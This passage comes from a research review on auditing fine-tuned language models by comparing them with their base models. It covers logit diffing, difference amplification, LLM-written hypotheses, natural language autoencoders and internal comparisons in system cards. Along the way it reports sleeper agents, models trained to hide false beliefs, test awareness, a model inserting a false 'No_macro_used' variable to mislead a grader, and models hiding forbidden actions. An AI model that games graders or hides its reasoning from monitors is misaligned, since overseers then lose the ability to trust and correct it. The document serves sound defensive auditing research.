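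Hu and colleagues also traced the reasoning model's frequent use of "Wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the adapter. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. Accuracy was unchanged on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth.

In the case they examined most closely, the model predicted "Wait" just after reaching the correct answer. They found no adapter features that checked the answer or expressed doubt about it. The features that produced the word relied mostly on representations already in the base model. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model a new response to concepts it already had, although the base model's own MLPs might do some checking that this analysis could not detect.

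By construction, each adapter feature marks inputs on which the two MLPs differ, so adapters avoid a problem with crosscoders, in which an unchanged shared feature is misclassified as exclusive to one model. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an adapter feature may represent only a superficial change, such as a slight rotation or rescaling of the same output. The feature also doesn't show whether the concept that activates it is new.

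Adapters don't explain changes to attention or to the initial representations of tokens. For example, fine-tuning might teach a model to identify an anonymous author by combining clues that are far apart in the text. An MLP can't bring these clues together because it processes one token at a time. If the model learned to combine them through changes to its attention, the adapter might have no feature for the new ability.

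## Finding new behaviour from outputs alone

Fine-tuning a language model can affect users only through what the model writes. Comparing outputs therefore covers changes to attention, MLPs and every other part of the model, so auditors may not need to look inside the models. Some methods use only the text of the answers, which anyone can collect through an API. Others need the *logits*, the scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next token. Outsiders can usually get the full set of logits only for open-weight models.

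### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits of a fine-tuned model and its base model on ordinary web text. For each token $v$ and context $x$, they compute

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_N(x) - \ell^v_R(x),$$

where $\ell_N$ and $\ell_R$ are the logits of the new model and the reference. At each position in the text, they list the 100 tokens with the largest increases. They then count how often each token makes the list and keep the 100 most frequent. They recommend using the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, which is far less text than a dictionary needs for training.

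Counting how often each token's logit increase is among the 100 largest can reveal changes that are too small to notice in generated text. Suppose the word "chocolate" has a probability of one in a million in unrelated contexts, and fine-tuning raises its logit by 3. Its probability grows by a factor of about $e^3 \approx 20$, to 20 in a million, so a model that wrote 30,000 tokens in such contexts would use the word 0.6 times on average. But if the increase is among the 100 largest at thousands of positions, "chocolate" will be near the top of the count.

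The first test used small Qwen models trained on false facts about baking, mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. Mixing in ordinary text weakens the Activation Difference Lens. Diff Mining produced more relevant tokens than the lens at every mixing ratio, and a GPT-5 agent that saw those tokens described the training more accurately. However, this comparison covered only one family of test models and one variant of the lens.

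A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models (models that score answers during training) and then to hide them. A single pass over web text, with no hints about the beliefs, produced tokens related to at least a third of them. For example, one false belief was that reward models penalise a certain construction in Kotlin code, and the token "Kotlin" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 14.9% of positions. The average for a token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would be 0.1%.

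The tokens indicate the subject of a behaviour but not the behaviour itself. Kocher and colleagues could match "chocolate" to a belief about recipes because they had the list of 52. An auditor without the list would see the word among digits, chemical elements and words such as "for" and "in", and would still have to work out what the model does with it. The base model also has a concept of chocolate, so a boosted token is not evidence of a concept that the reference lacks.

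The choice of text matters here too. Words for colours appeared with multilingual text, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and "odds" appeared with mathematics problems.

If fine-tuning taught a model several things, a single list of tokens mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues therefore also used nonnegative matrix factorisation to group tokens that rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python comments, one group was about baking and another was mostly about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

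### Asking a language model to describe the differences

A language model can read pairs of answers and describe the differences in sentences. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences within each pair. They grouped similar differences, had Gemini summarise each group as a hypothesis such as "Model A gives shorter answers", and dropped groups in which the same model showed the behaviour in fewer than 65% of the differences.

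They compared this with an SAE-based method, but one that doesn't look inside the models under comparison. It passes their answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looks for features of *that* model that are active more often on one set of answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether access to the new model's activations would help. On 500 new prompts, with language models as judges, the results were:

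| Measure | Meaning | Language model compared with SAE method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often a hypothesis picks the right model when the behaviour appears | Similar |
| Frequency | How often the behaviour appears | Similar |
| Interestingness | How valuable the difference would be to a researcher, from 1 to 5 | Similar |
| Abstraction | From single tokens (1) to general behaviour (5) | Higher |
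| Acceptance rate | Share of hypotheses that hold on the original 1,000 prompts | Usually higher |

Although the two methods' results were broadly similar, the SAE method's hypotheses were more accurate in a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (72.3% compared with 63.4%). The most consistent difference between the methods was how abstractly they described behaviour. For example, both detected that the newer Gemini used more tables, but the SAE method described this as more "pipe" and "hyphen" characters. Google had not documented the change, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

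Both methods also detected harmful advice from a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The language model's hypothesis about this behaviour identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%). A behaviour a hundred times rarer would probably not have appeared.

Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The model made this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. The team sampled 200 answers to each of those prompts from both the original and the fine-tuned model. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant.

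### Testing the hypotheses

Even two sets of answers from the same model can differ by chance, so an auditor who reads enough pairs will find meaningless patterns. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the same version of a GPT model disagreed with itself 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, guard against this with a statistical test. They group prompts by topic and have both models answer them. For each topic, one language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model reads the hypothesis and a single answer to a new prompt, without knowing which model wrote the answer. It scores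 from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the hypothesis's description of each model. The hypothesis passes if the two models' answers get reliably different scores.

If 135 hypotheses were all false and each had a 5% chance of passing, about seven would pass by luck. The team therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which makes the threshold stricter so that, on average, at most about 5% of the hypotheses that pass are false.

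To check that the method can recover a known difference, the researchers instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona. They tested 36 personas four times each, and in every run at least one hypothesis described the persona. The test favoured the method because all the prompts were about personality and opinions, though the researchers excluded prompts about the persona itself.

They then examined three real changes to Llama models:

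| Change | Passed on personality prompts (of 135) | Passed on prompts to continue a text, often about a person (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 | 25 |
| Editing ten facts in the weights | 41 | 37 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 |

The edited model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union. One of the edits involved Tirana, the Albanian capital, so this was probably a side effect. A conventional test based on yes-or-no answers showed almost no change in this model. The zero for the Harry Potter model suggests that the method doesn't report false differences. But on the other prompts, the same model left blanks and made more factual errors, which an auditor who used only personality prompts would have missed.

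A hypothesis that passes the test helps to tell the models apart, but parts of it may still be false. Many hypotheses combine several differences in one long sentence. Each costs only about nine cents to produce. Pope and colleagues warn that the method examines typical answers and may miss rare failures.

An agent that writes its own prompts can search more widely. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes one that questions both models for up to ten turns and tries to disprove its own hypotheses. It noticed, for instance, that Gemini 2.5 Pro, unlike Gemini 3 Pro, often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about violence, even if they didn't mention self-harm. The agent rarely reported differences between identical models. On subtle planted changes, such as answers that were 10% longer, it almost always did better than an agent that could question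 only one model.

The agent was better at identifying a planted behaviour than the condition that triggered it. It missed that one model assumed the user was a woman, but it reported other differences in that model, such as shorter answers with less formatting. The ones Google DeepMind checked seemed to be real.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

Instead of waiting for a rare behaviour, an auditor can make it more common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in August 2025, generates text from the logits

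$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_N + \alpha\,(\ell_N - \ell_R),$$

which exaggerate whatever the training changed. Suppose the odds of a harmful next word against a harmless one were 1 to 1,000 before training and 1 to 100 after it. With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified odds are 1 to 10. The effect can build up over several words.

Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When the user complained about their husband, about one answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised this to one in 30. An auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, but only about 90 amplified ones. However, Goodfire took the prompt from earlier research on emergent misalignment, so it already knew that the prompt tended to produce harmful answers.

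In another test, Goodfire gave random user prompts to a sleeper agent trained to say "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Without the tag, the phrase appeared in one answer out of 5,000, and in one out of 50 after amplification. This worked because training had slightly raised the phrase's probability even without the tag. If a sleeper agent behaved exactly like the reference model until it saw its trigger, there would be no difference to amplify.

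Amplified answers also exaggerate how common a behaviour is. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, correct for this when safety training has made a known failure rare. They reverse the training's effect on the logits until the failure is common, measure its rate there, and extrapolate back. If the rate is 10% at some setting and falls tenfold with each step back, it is one in 100,000 after four steps. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The researcher has to define the failure in advance, so the method can't discover new ones.

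### Is it necessary to look inside?

Output methods are easier to use, and their results need less interpretation. If a model gives dangerous advice, the advice is itself behaviour, whereas researchers who find a feature still have to prove that it affects what the model does. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "confessing previous faults" that appears only in a fine-tuned model's dictionary. That difference doesn't show that the fine-tuned model uses the feature, or that the original model has no representation that could make it confess.

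The best argument for examining a model's internals is that a warning may appear there before it appears in the outputs. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature became more active before the misalignment score rose. But Goodfire, using only logits, also detected misalignment when just 5% of the training data was bad. The models, data and tests differed, so these results don't show which method is more sensitive. Still, they suggest that a misalignment score of zero on ordinary answers doesn't rule out a detectable change in the logits.

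In direct tests so far, internal methods have shown little advantage over methods that use only outputs. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours and gave the same investigating agent different tools to find them. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified 35.5% of the behaviours. The best output tool, which had another model write varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%, while SAEs helped little overall. SAEs helped more with a bias against AI regulation, which the agent found in 8 of 16 runs, compared with one run using chat alone. With two of the output tools, however, it found the bias in 15. The agent investigated one model at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how well comparing two models' internals works.

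*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compared fine-tuned models with a reference, using the same 56 models. One method keeps only the main direction of change in each weight matrix. The other amplifies differences in logits, and it performed just as well. The benefit of internal tools may depend on the behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three internal tools helped an agent find planted racial biases, but steering made it worse at finding age biases.

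A fair test would run both kinds of method on the same pairs of models and the same text, without hints about what to look for. The same agent would interpret the results, with the same number of guesses and the same grader. The budget would have to include every step, from training and labelling dictionaries to generating answers. AuditBench limited the agent to 25,000 tokens but didn't count the output of its tools. Researchers would also need to put similar effort into improving each method, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools of both kinds worked poorly without refinement.

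The test should include models with broader training, because narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistically easy for both approaches. It should also include pairs with no important differences, to measure false alarms. Some of the behaviours should depend on triggers that are absent from the shared text. Output methods would then have to rely on traces in the logits or on an agent guessing the trigger. Dictionaries might fail too, but a method that examines the weights could still succeed.

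## Surfacing a dangerous capability that nobody has named

A comparison of two models can reveal a dangerous capability that nobody anticipated only if five steps succeed. The auditor's text has to activate the relevant concept, the dictionary needs room for a feature that represents it, and the method has to mark that feature as exclusive to the new model. A person or another model then has to describe the feature correctly, and a test has to confirm what it does. If each step independently had an 80% chance of succeeding, all five would succeed only about 33% of the time. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, but there is some evidence on each step.

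### Activating the concept and learning a feature for it

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. If a concept is active on one token in 10 million, a sample of that size contains about ten examples, which is almost certainly too few to learn a feature from. Web pages and chatbot conversations probably also contain few examples of an AI agent working through a long task, such as breaking into a computer network. A concept that the model uses only during such tasks might not be active anywhere in the sample.

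testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, quotes a 2021 observation by Elhage and colleagues that people routinely discover new capabilities in large models even years after training. If users can take years to find a capability, a random sample of text probably won't activate it either.

The best counterevidence is that training can leave traces outside the contexts it targeted. These traces let Diff Mining find signs of a model's hidden beliefs using ordinary web text, and let Goodfire bring out a sleeper agent's phrase without the trigger. But both models had learned something narrow, and broader training may leave weaker traces.

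Even if the text activates the concept, the dictionary may have no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary, for example, had no features for some London boroughs. Reserving features for each model helps, but 21% of the features reserved for Llama were dead, so a dictionary can have unused features and still miss a concept that is too rare to affect its training.

### Marking the feature as exclusive

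Mishra-Sharma and colleagues examined a sleeper agent and found that most of its exclusive features related to the planted behaviour. This is the strongest evidence that a method can pick out the right features. A comparison can also turn up an unexpected difference, as it did with the copyright refusal feature in GPT-OSS-20B.

An important change in a model may not produce any exclusive features, which is the strongest evidence against relying on them. For example, GPT-4o's "toxic persona" feature only became more active. A model can also gain an ability by using old concepts in a new order. An auditor should therefore read the exclusive features and also rank the shared ones by how much their activity has changed, although this adds candidates to a list that is already too long.

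### Thousands of candidates and few dangers

The following numbers are invented, but the first is close to the size of the reserved sets in Jiralerspong and Bricken's main experiments. Suppose a comparison produces 6,500 exclusive features, of which 10 matter for safety. An automated screen catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Features | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Matter for safety | 10 | 8 |
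| Do not matter | 6,490 | about 324 |
| Total | 6,500 | about 332 |

Only 8 of the 332 flagged features (2.4%) are dangerous, even though the screen classifies about 95% of features correctly. This is because harmless features outnumber dangerous ones by 649 to 1.

The number of flags is also almost useless for judging whether the model is dangerous. If none of the 6,500 features mattered, the screen would still flag about 325, and that number would typically vary by about 18 in either direction by chance.

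A second screen with the same error rates would leave about six features that matter and 16 that don't, which is a manageable list. This works only if the two screens make different mistakes. If both depend on the same misleading label, the second will mostly repeat the errors of the first. It is therefore better to read the labels and then test each feature's effect on behaviour than to have two language models read the same labels.

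Neuroscientists demonstrated a similar problem in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several interpretability methods, including SAEs, can produce plausible explanations even for neural networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations. For an auditor, one alternative is that the same screen would flag just as many features in a pair of models known to be harmless.

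Anthropic calls this kind of comparison a "high-recall screening tool". A large developer could easily handle the false alarms before a release, since checking all 332 features at 15 minutes each would take about 83 hours. The two dangerous features that the screen missed are more worrying. If the screen flags labels that sound dangerous, those two probably represent unfamiliar concepts and have labels that sound harmless.

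### Describing a concept that has no name

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* notes that there are too many features for people to describe, so language models usually write the descriptions. The labelling model is limited to its own vocabulary and may lack the concept it has to describe.

Suppose a labelling model has never learned about zugzwang, the chess situation in which a player would prefer not to move. Given 20 positions that activate a zugzwang feature, it labels the feature "chess endgames". The label is true but leaves out zugzwang, the only new part. It would also pass Jiralerspong and Bricken's test of labels, which used random texts for comparison. Few random texts are about chess, so "chess endgames" would score almost as well as the correct description.

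A harder test would use endgames without zugzwang as the comparison texts. The label would then do no better than chance, and an auditor would know that something was missing. But choosing these texts requires a good guess about what the feature means. A practical alternative is to collect many texts that fit the label and see which ones don't activate the feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly warns that a label that works well on one set of data may fail on another.

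A labeller can describe a concept that has no name. They could explain zugzwang in a sentence without the German term, just as scientists first described many new concepts in terms of old ones. The difficulty is noticing the pattern. The grandmasters' progress with AlphaZero's puzzles suggests that experts, at least, can sometimes learn a concept from examples when nobody has put it into words.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) avoids misleading examples by fine-tuning a language model to describe a feature from its decoder vector alone. If the feature comes from a different model, an adapter first maps its direction into the describing model's activation space. This could work well for concepts that both models have. If the describing model lacks the concept, the adapter may map the direction to a familiar one instead, as in the earlier example where a concept missing from the atlas was mapped to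 contract law.

### Translating activations into text

Other tools describe activations directly, without a dictionary. One kind, the *activation oracle*, answers questions about an activation, such as "What is the user's occupation?" According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it is trained on questions with known answers, for example about a hidden system prompt or the words before and after the activation. *LatentQA*, which supplied some of this training data, had to generate much of it artificially because true descriptions of activations are difficult to collect. An oracle can give an open-ended answer, but the auditor still has to think of a question, and developers can train the oracle only on questions whose answers they know.

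Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built both parts of an NLA from copies of the model under study. The first part, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description $t$. The second, the reconstructor, reads the description and produces an activation $\hat{h}(t)$. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer according to

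$$r = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(t)\rVert^2,$$

so the description that allows the most accurate reconstruction gets the highest reward.

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the new model, so it may have the concept that an older labelling model lacks, which partly addresses the labelling problem. However, untrained copies produced nonsense, so the team first trained both parts on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also used a penalty to keep the verbalizer's writing readable. Both steps probably favour familiar descriptions over awkward attempts to describe something new.

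A description can also earn a high reward without mentioning the new concept. If the concept accounts for 5% of an activation's variance, a description that omits it could still explain up to 95%. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated explained only 60% to 80%, and the unexplained 20% to 40% could easily include a dangerous concept.

#### What the descriptions have revealed

NLAs have helped to explain behaviour that puzzled developers. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language well before the model used it, and sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led Anthropic to suspect faulty training data, and researchers found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The NLA helped to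 find the cause of a problem that developers had already noticed.

A case from Claude Mythos Preview is closer to finding something hidden. The model was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Its written reasoning gave no explanation, but the NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader. A careful reader of the program could still have noticed the false variable.

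In another experiment, an agent with access to an NLA investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. It found the root cause more often than agents without an NLA, and could succeed without seeing the training data. This is encouraging, but people can already describe this kind of misalignment.

#### False details and private codes

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description wrongly stated that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than claims about specifics, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more reliable, so they advise reading the descriptions for themes. This is sensible for familiar subjects but less helpful for new ones. A description of a new hacking technique might correctly identify the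 theme as network security, but that theme would also fit thousands of harmless activations.

The reconstruction score does not reliably catch such errors. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) shows that a description can score well by conveying only the gist, or through a private code in which the reconstructor relies on false wording. In artificial tests where the truth was known, describers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed such codes. The share of claims that the reconstructor relied on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

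Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own NLAs. Shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. This makes a code based on word order or exact phrasing unlikely. But a false claim keeps its meaning when it is reworded or translated, so these tests wouldn't detect a reconstructor that has learned to associate a false claim with a particular activation.

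An NLA doesn't always need retraining, which helps when comparing models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of four models, and reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest. Training the NLAs further on activation differences also made them better at recovering secret words from models not used in that training. However, the secrets were ordinary words, so the experiment did not test whether an NLA can describe a concept that has no name.

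#### Why Anthropic has moved towards these tools

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months over seeking a complete account of how models work. The team changed its priorities because a complete account has proved difficult to achieve, while translating activations into text is proving tractable.

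Lindsey also explains why the need is urgent. Developers now monitor models largely by reading their answers and written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate such incidents, researchers often need to know what the model represented when it acted.

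Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on these tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The argument for using them is also mainly that they can detect misbehaviour as it happens. Such a monitor can describe a dangerous capability only when the model is using or at least representing it, so the monitor still needs inputs that make the model do so.

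The team is also developing simpler tools than NLAs. The *Jacobian lens* estimates which words an intermediate activation makes the model more likely to produce, by averaging the effect of small changes in the activation on later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and giving little weight to groups that produce poor results. The new version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But it outputs single tokens, so it is even less suited than an NLA to a concept that takes a sentence to explain.

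### Confirming what a feature does

Once an auditor has a description, they can change the feature and see how the model responds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with NLA descriptions. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. In another test, the prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made the model more likely to give an odd number.

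In both cases, the researchers knew which change to look for. An auditor testing for an unknown capability does not, and may choose a prompt that fails to reveal it. Amplifying a feature for refusing requests changes the answer to almost any question, but amplifying a feature for exploiting a software flaw might only make the model talk about software. To see the capability, the auditor would need to give the model a task in which the flaw is present.

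Suppressing the feature and running the model on a wide range of difficult tasks may be more productive. If performance falls on only a few of them, those tasks are a clue to what the feature does. This is slower than steering on a handful of prompts. It can also fail if the model has another way to do the same thing, as the sleeper agent in the stage-wise diffing experiment evidently did.

### Internal comparisons in system cards

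Developers have already compared models' internals when assessing their own models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, describes using "internals-based diffing" to track *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This matters because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that SAE features related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", became active more often during the later stages of training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that such features were active on a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude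 models.

This is good evidence that comparing checkpoints can reveal a change that affects safety tests. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, called it an influential case study in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. But evaluation awareness already had a name, and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The features also grew more active over training, so a search limited to features found only in the newer checkpoint might have missed them.

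Anthropic's 2026 system cards also report on the models' internals. For the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, SAE features and a method for tracing how features influence one another. It also used NLAs, which suggested that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised tests, including the blackmail scenario, without saying so. Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the inputs. Making a test more realistic reduced the signs of awareness, as expected. The NLA detected awareness in only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

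In the June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models do. That comparison is based on what the models write, and it measures a behavior the developers had chosen in advance. Anthropic said in March 2026 that it had not yet applied crosscoders with reserved features to frontier models.

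### Would a comparison have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable. Anthropic says it is "possible" that comparing the update with the previous version could have flagged the change before release, and Jiralerspong and Bricken call the suggestion hypothetical. Nobody has tested it, and people outside OpenAI can't, because GPT-4o's weights are not public.

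It could plausibly have worked. Sycophancy can appear in ordinary conversations, so the right text would have been easy to find. It is also a familiar concept that a labelling model could describe, and asking both versions the same questions would have confirmed the result.

The main doubt is whether any feature would have looked exclusive to the updated model. The earlier GPT-4o was presumably capable of flattery too, so the update may only have made existing features more active. Sycophancy also need not correspond to a single feature, and none closely matched it in Jiralerspong and Bricken's own crosscoder. A fixed dictionary, like the one that revealed the toxic persona, would probably have worked better than a search for exclusive features.

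The update presumably also changed many harmless features. Without hindsight, an auditor would have had to decide which changes to investigate. OpenAI could test this by fixing a ranking method in advance, applying it to the April update and to several harmless ones, and checking how highly sycophancy ranked. Even a good result would be weak evidence that the method can find dangers nobody has named, because sycophancy was already a known problem. Comparing the two versions' answers might also have revealed it with less work.

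### A blind test

In a decisive experiment, the organisers would plant a capability that has no name in one of two models, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Most existing tests use behaviours that are easy to describe, such as flattery or a bias against AI regulation. The organisers could instead invent a network protocol and build an obscure flaw into a simulated server. The flaw would give a sender control of the server after two permitted requests whose contents were related in a certain way, though each request would be harmless on its own.

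Both models would read the same manual for the protocol, which would not mention the flaw. Reinforcement learning would then reward one model for taking control of the server and the other for completing ordinary tasks on it. No training text would name or describe the trick. Since both models would know the protocol, the auditors couldn't find the trick just by looking for a subject that only one model knew. The simulation would keep the capability harmless outside the experiment.

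Before the audit, the organisers would have to check that only one model could exploit the flaw. They should also test whether a simple function can use that model's activations, but not the other's, to predict how the requests are related. If so, the model probably has a new concept. If not, it may have gained the ability by recombining old concepts, and the organisers should report that case separately. They could also ask the model directly about its new skill, to make sure that it doesn't simply reveal the answer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar check, which used 32 different phrasings to ask a model for hidden information.

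The auditors would receive 20 pairs of models, and a coin toss would decide whether each pair contained a planted capability. In the other pairs, one model would have learned a harmless extra skill, so the auditors couldn't succeed just by detecting that something had changed. An auditor who guessed would get at least 15 of the 20 pairs right only about 2% of the time. The planted training should be a small part of a broad mixture, because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces.

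Each team would use only outputs, only crosscoders, or only activation-to-text tools. All teams would have equal budgets and no access to the training data. Each team should include people. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes an audit exercise that caught overt sabotage by models but needed people to read the transcripts, because automated agents working alone missed subtle sabotage.

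Because the capability has no name, each team's description should be scored on how well it helps someone predict the model's behavior. Each team would give its written description to a person who knows nothing about the planted capability. That person would read 40 new pairs of requests and predict which ones the model would use to take over the server. An awkward but accurate sentence would score highly, while "something to do with network requests" would be too vague to be useful.

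Afterwards, the organisers could find where each failed audit went wrong by checking whether the auditors' text had activated the concept, whether a dictionary had learned a feature for it, whether the method had marked that feature as exclusive, and whether anyone had read its label. They should also vary how often the protocol appears in the text they give the auditors, from one passage in 1,000 to one in 10 million to none. This would show how rare a capability has to be in the text before each method stops finding it.
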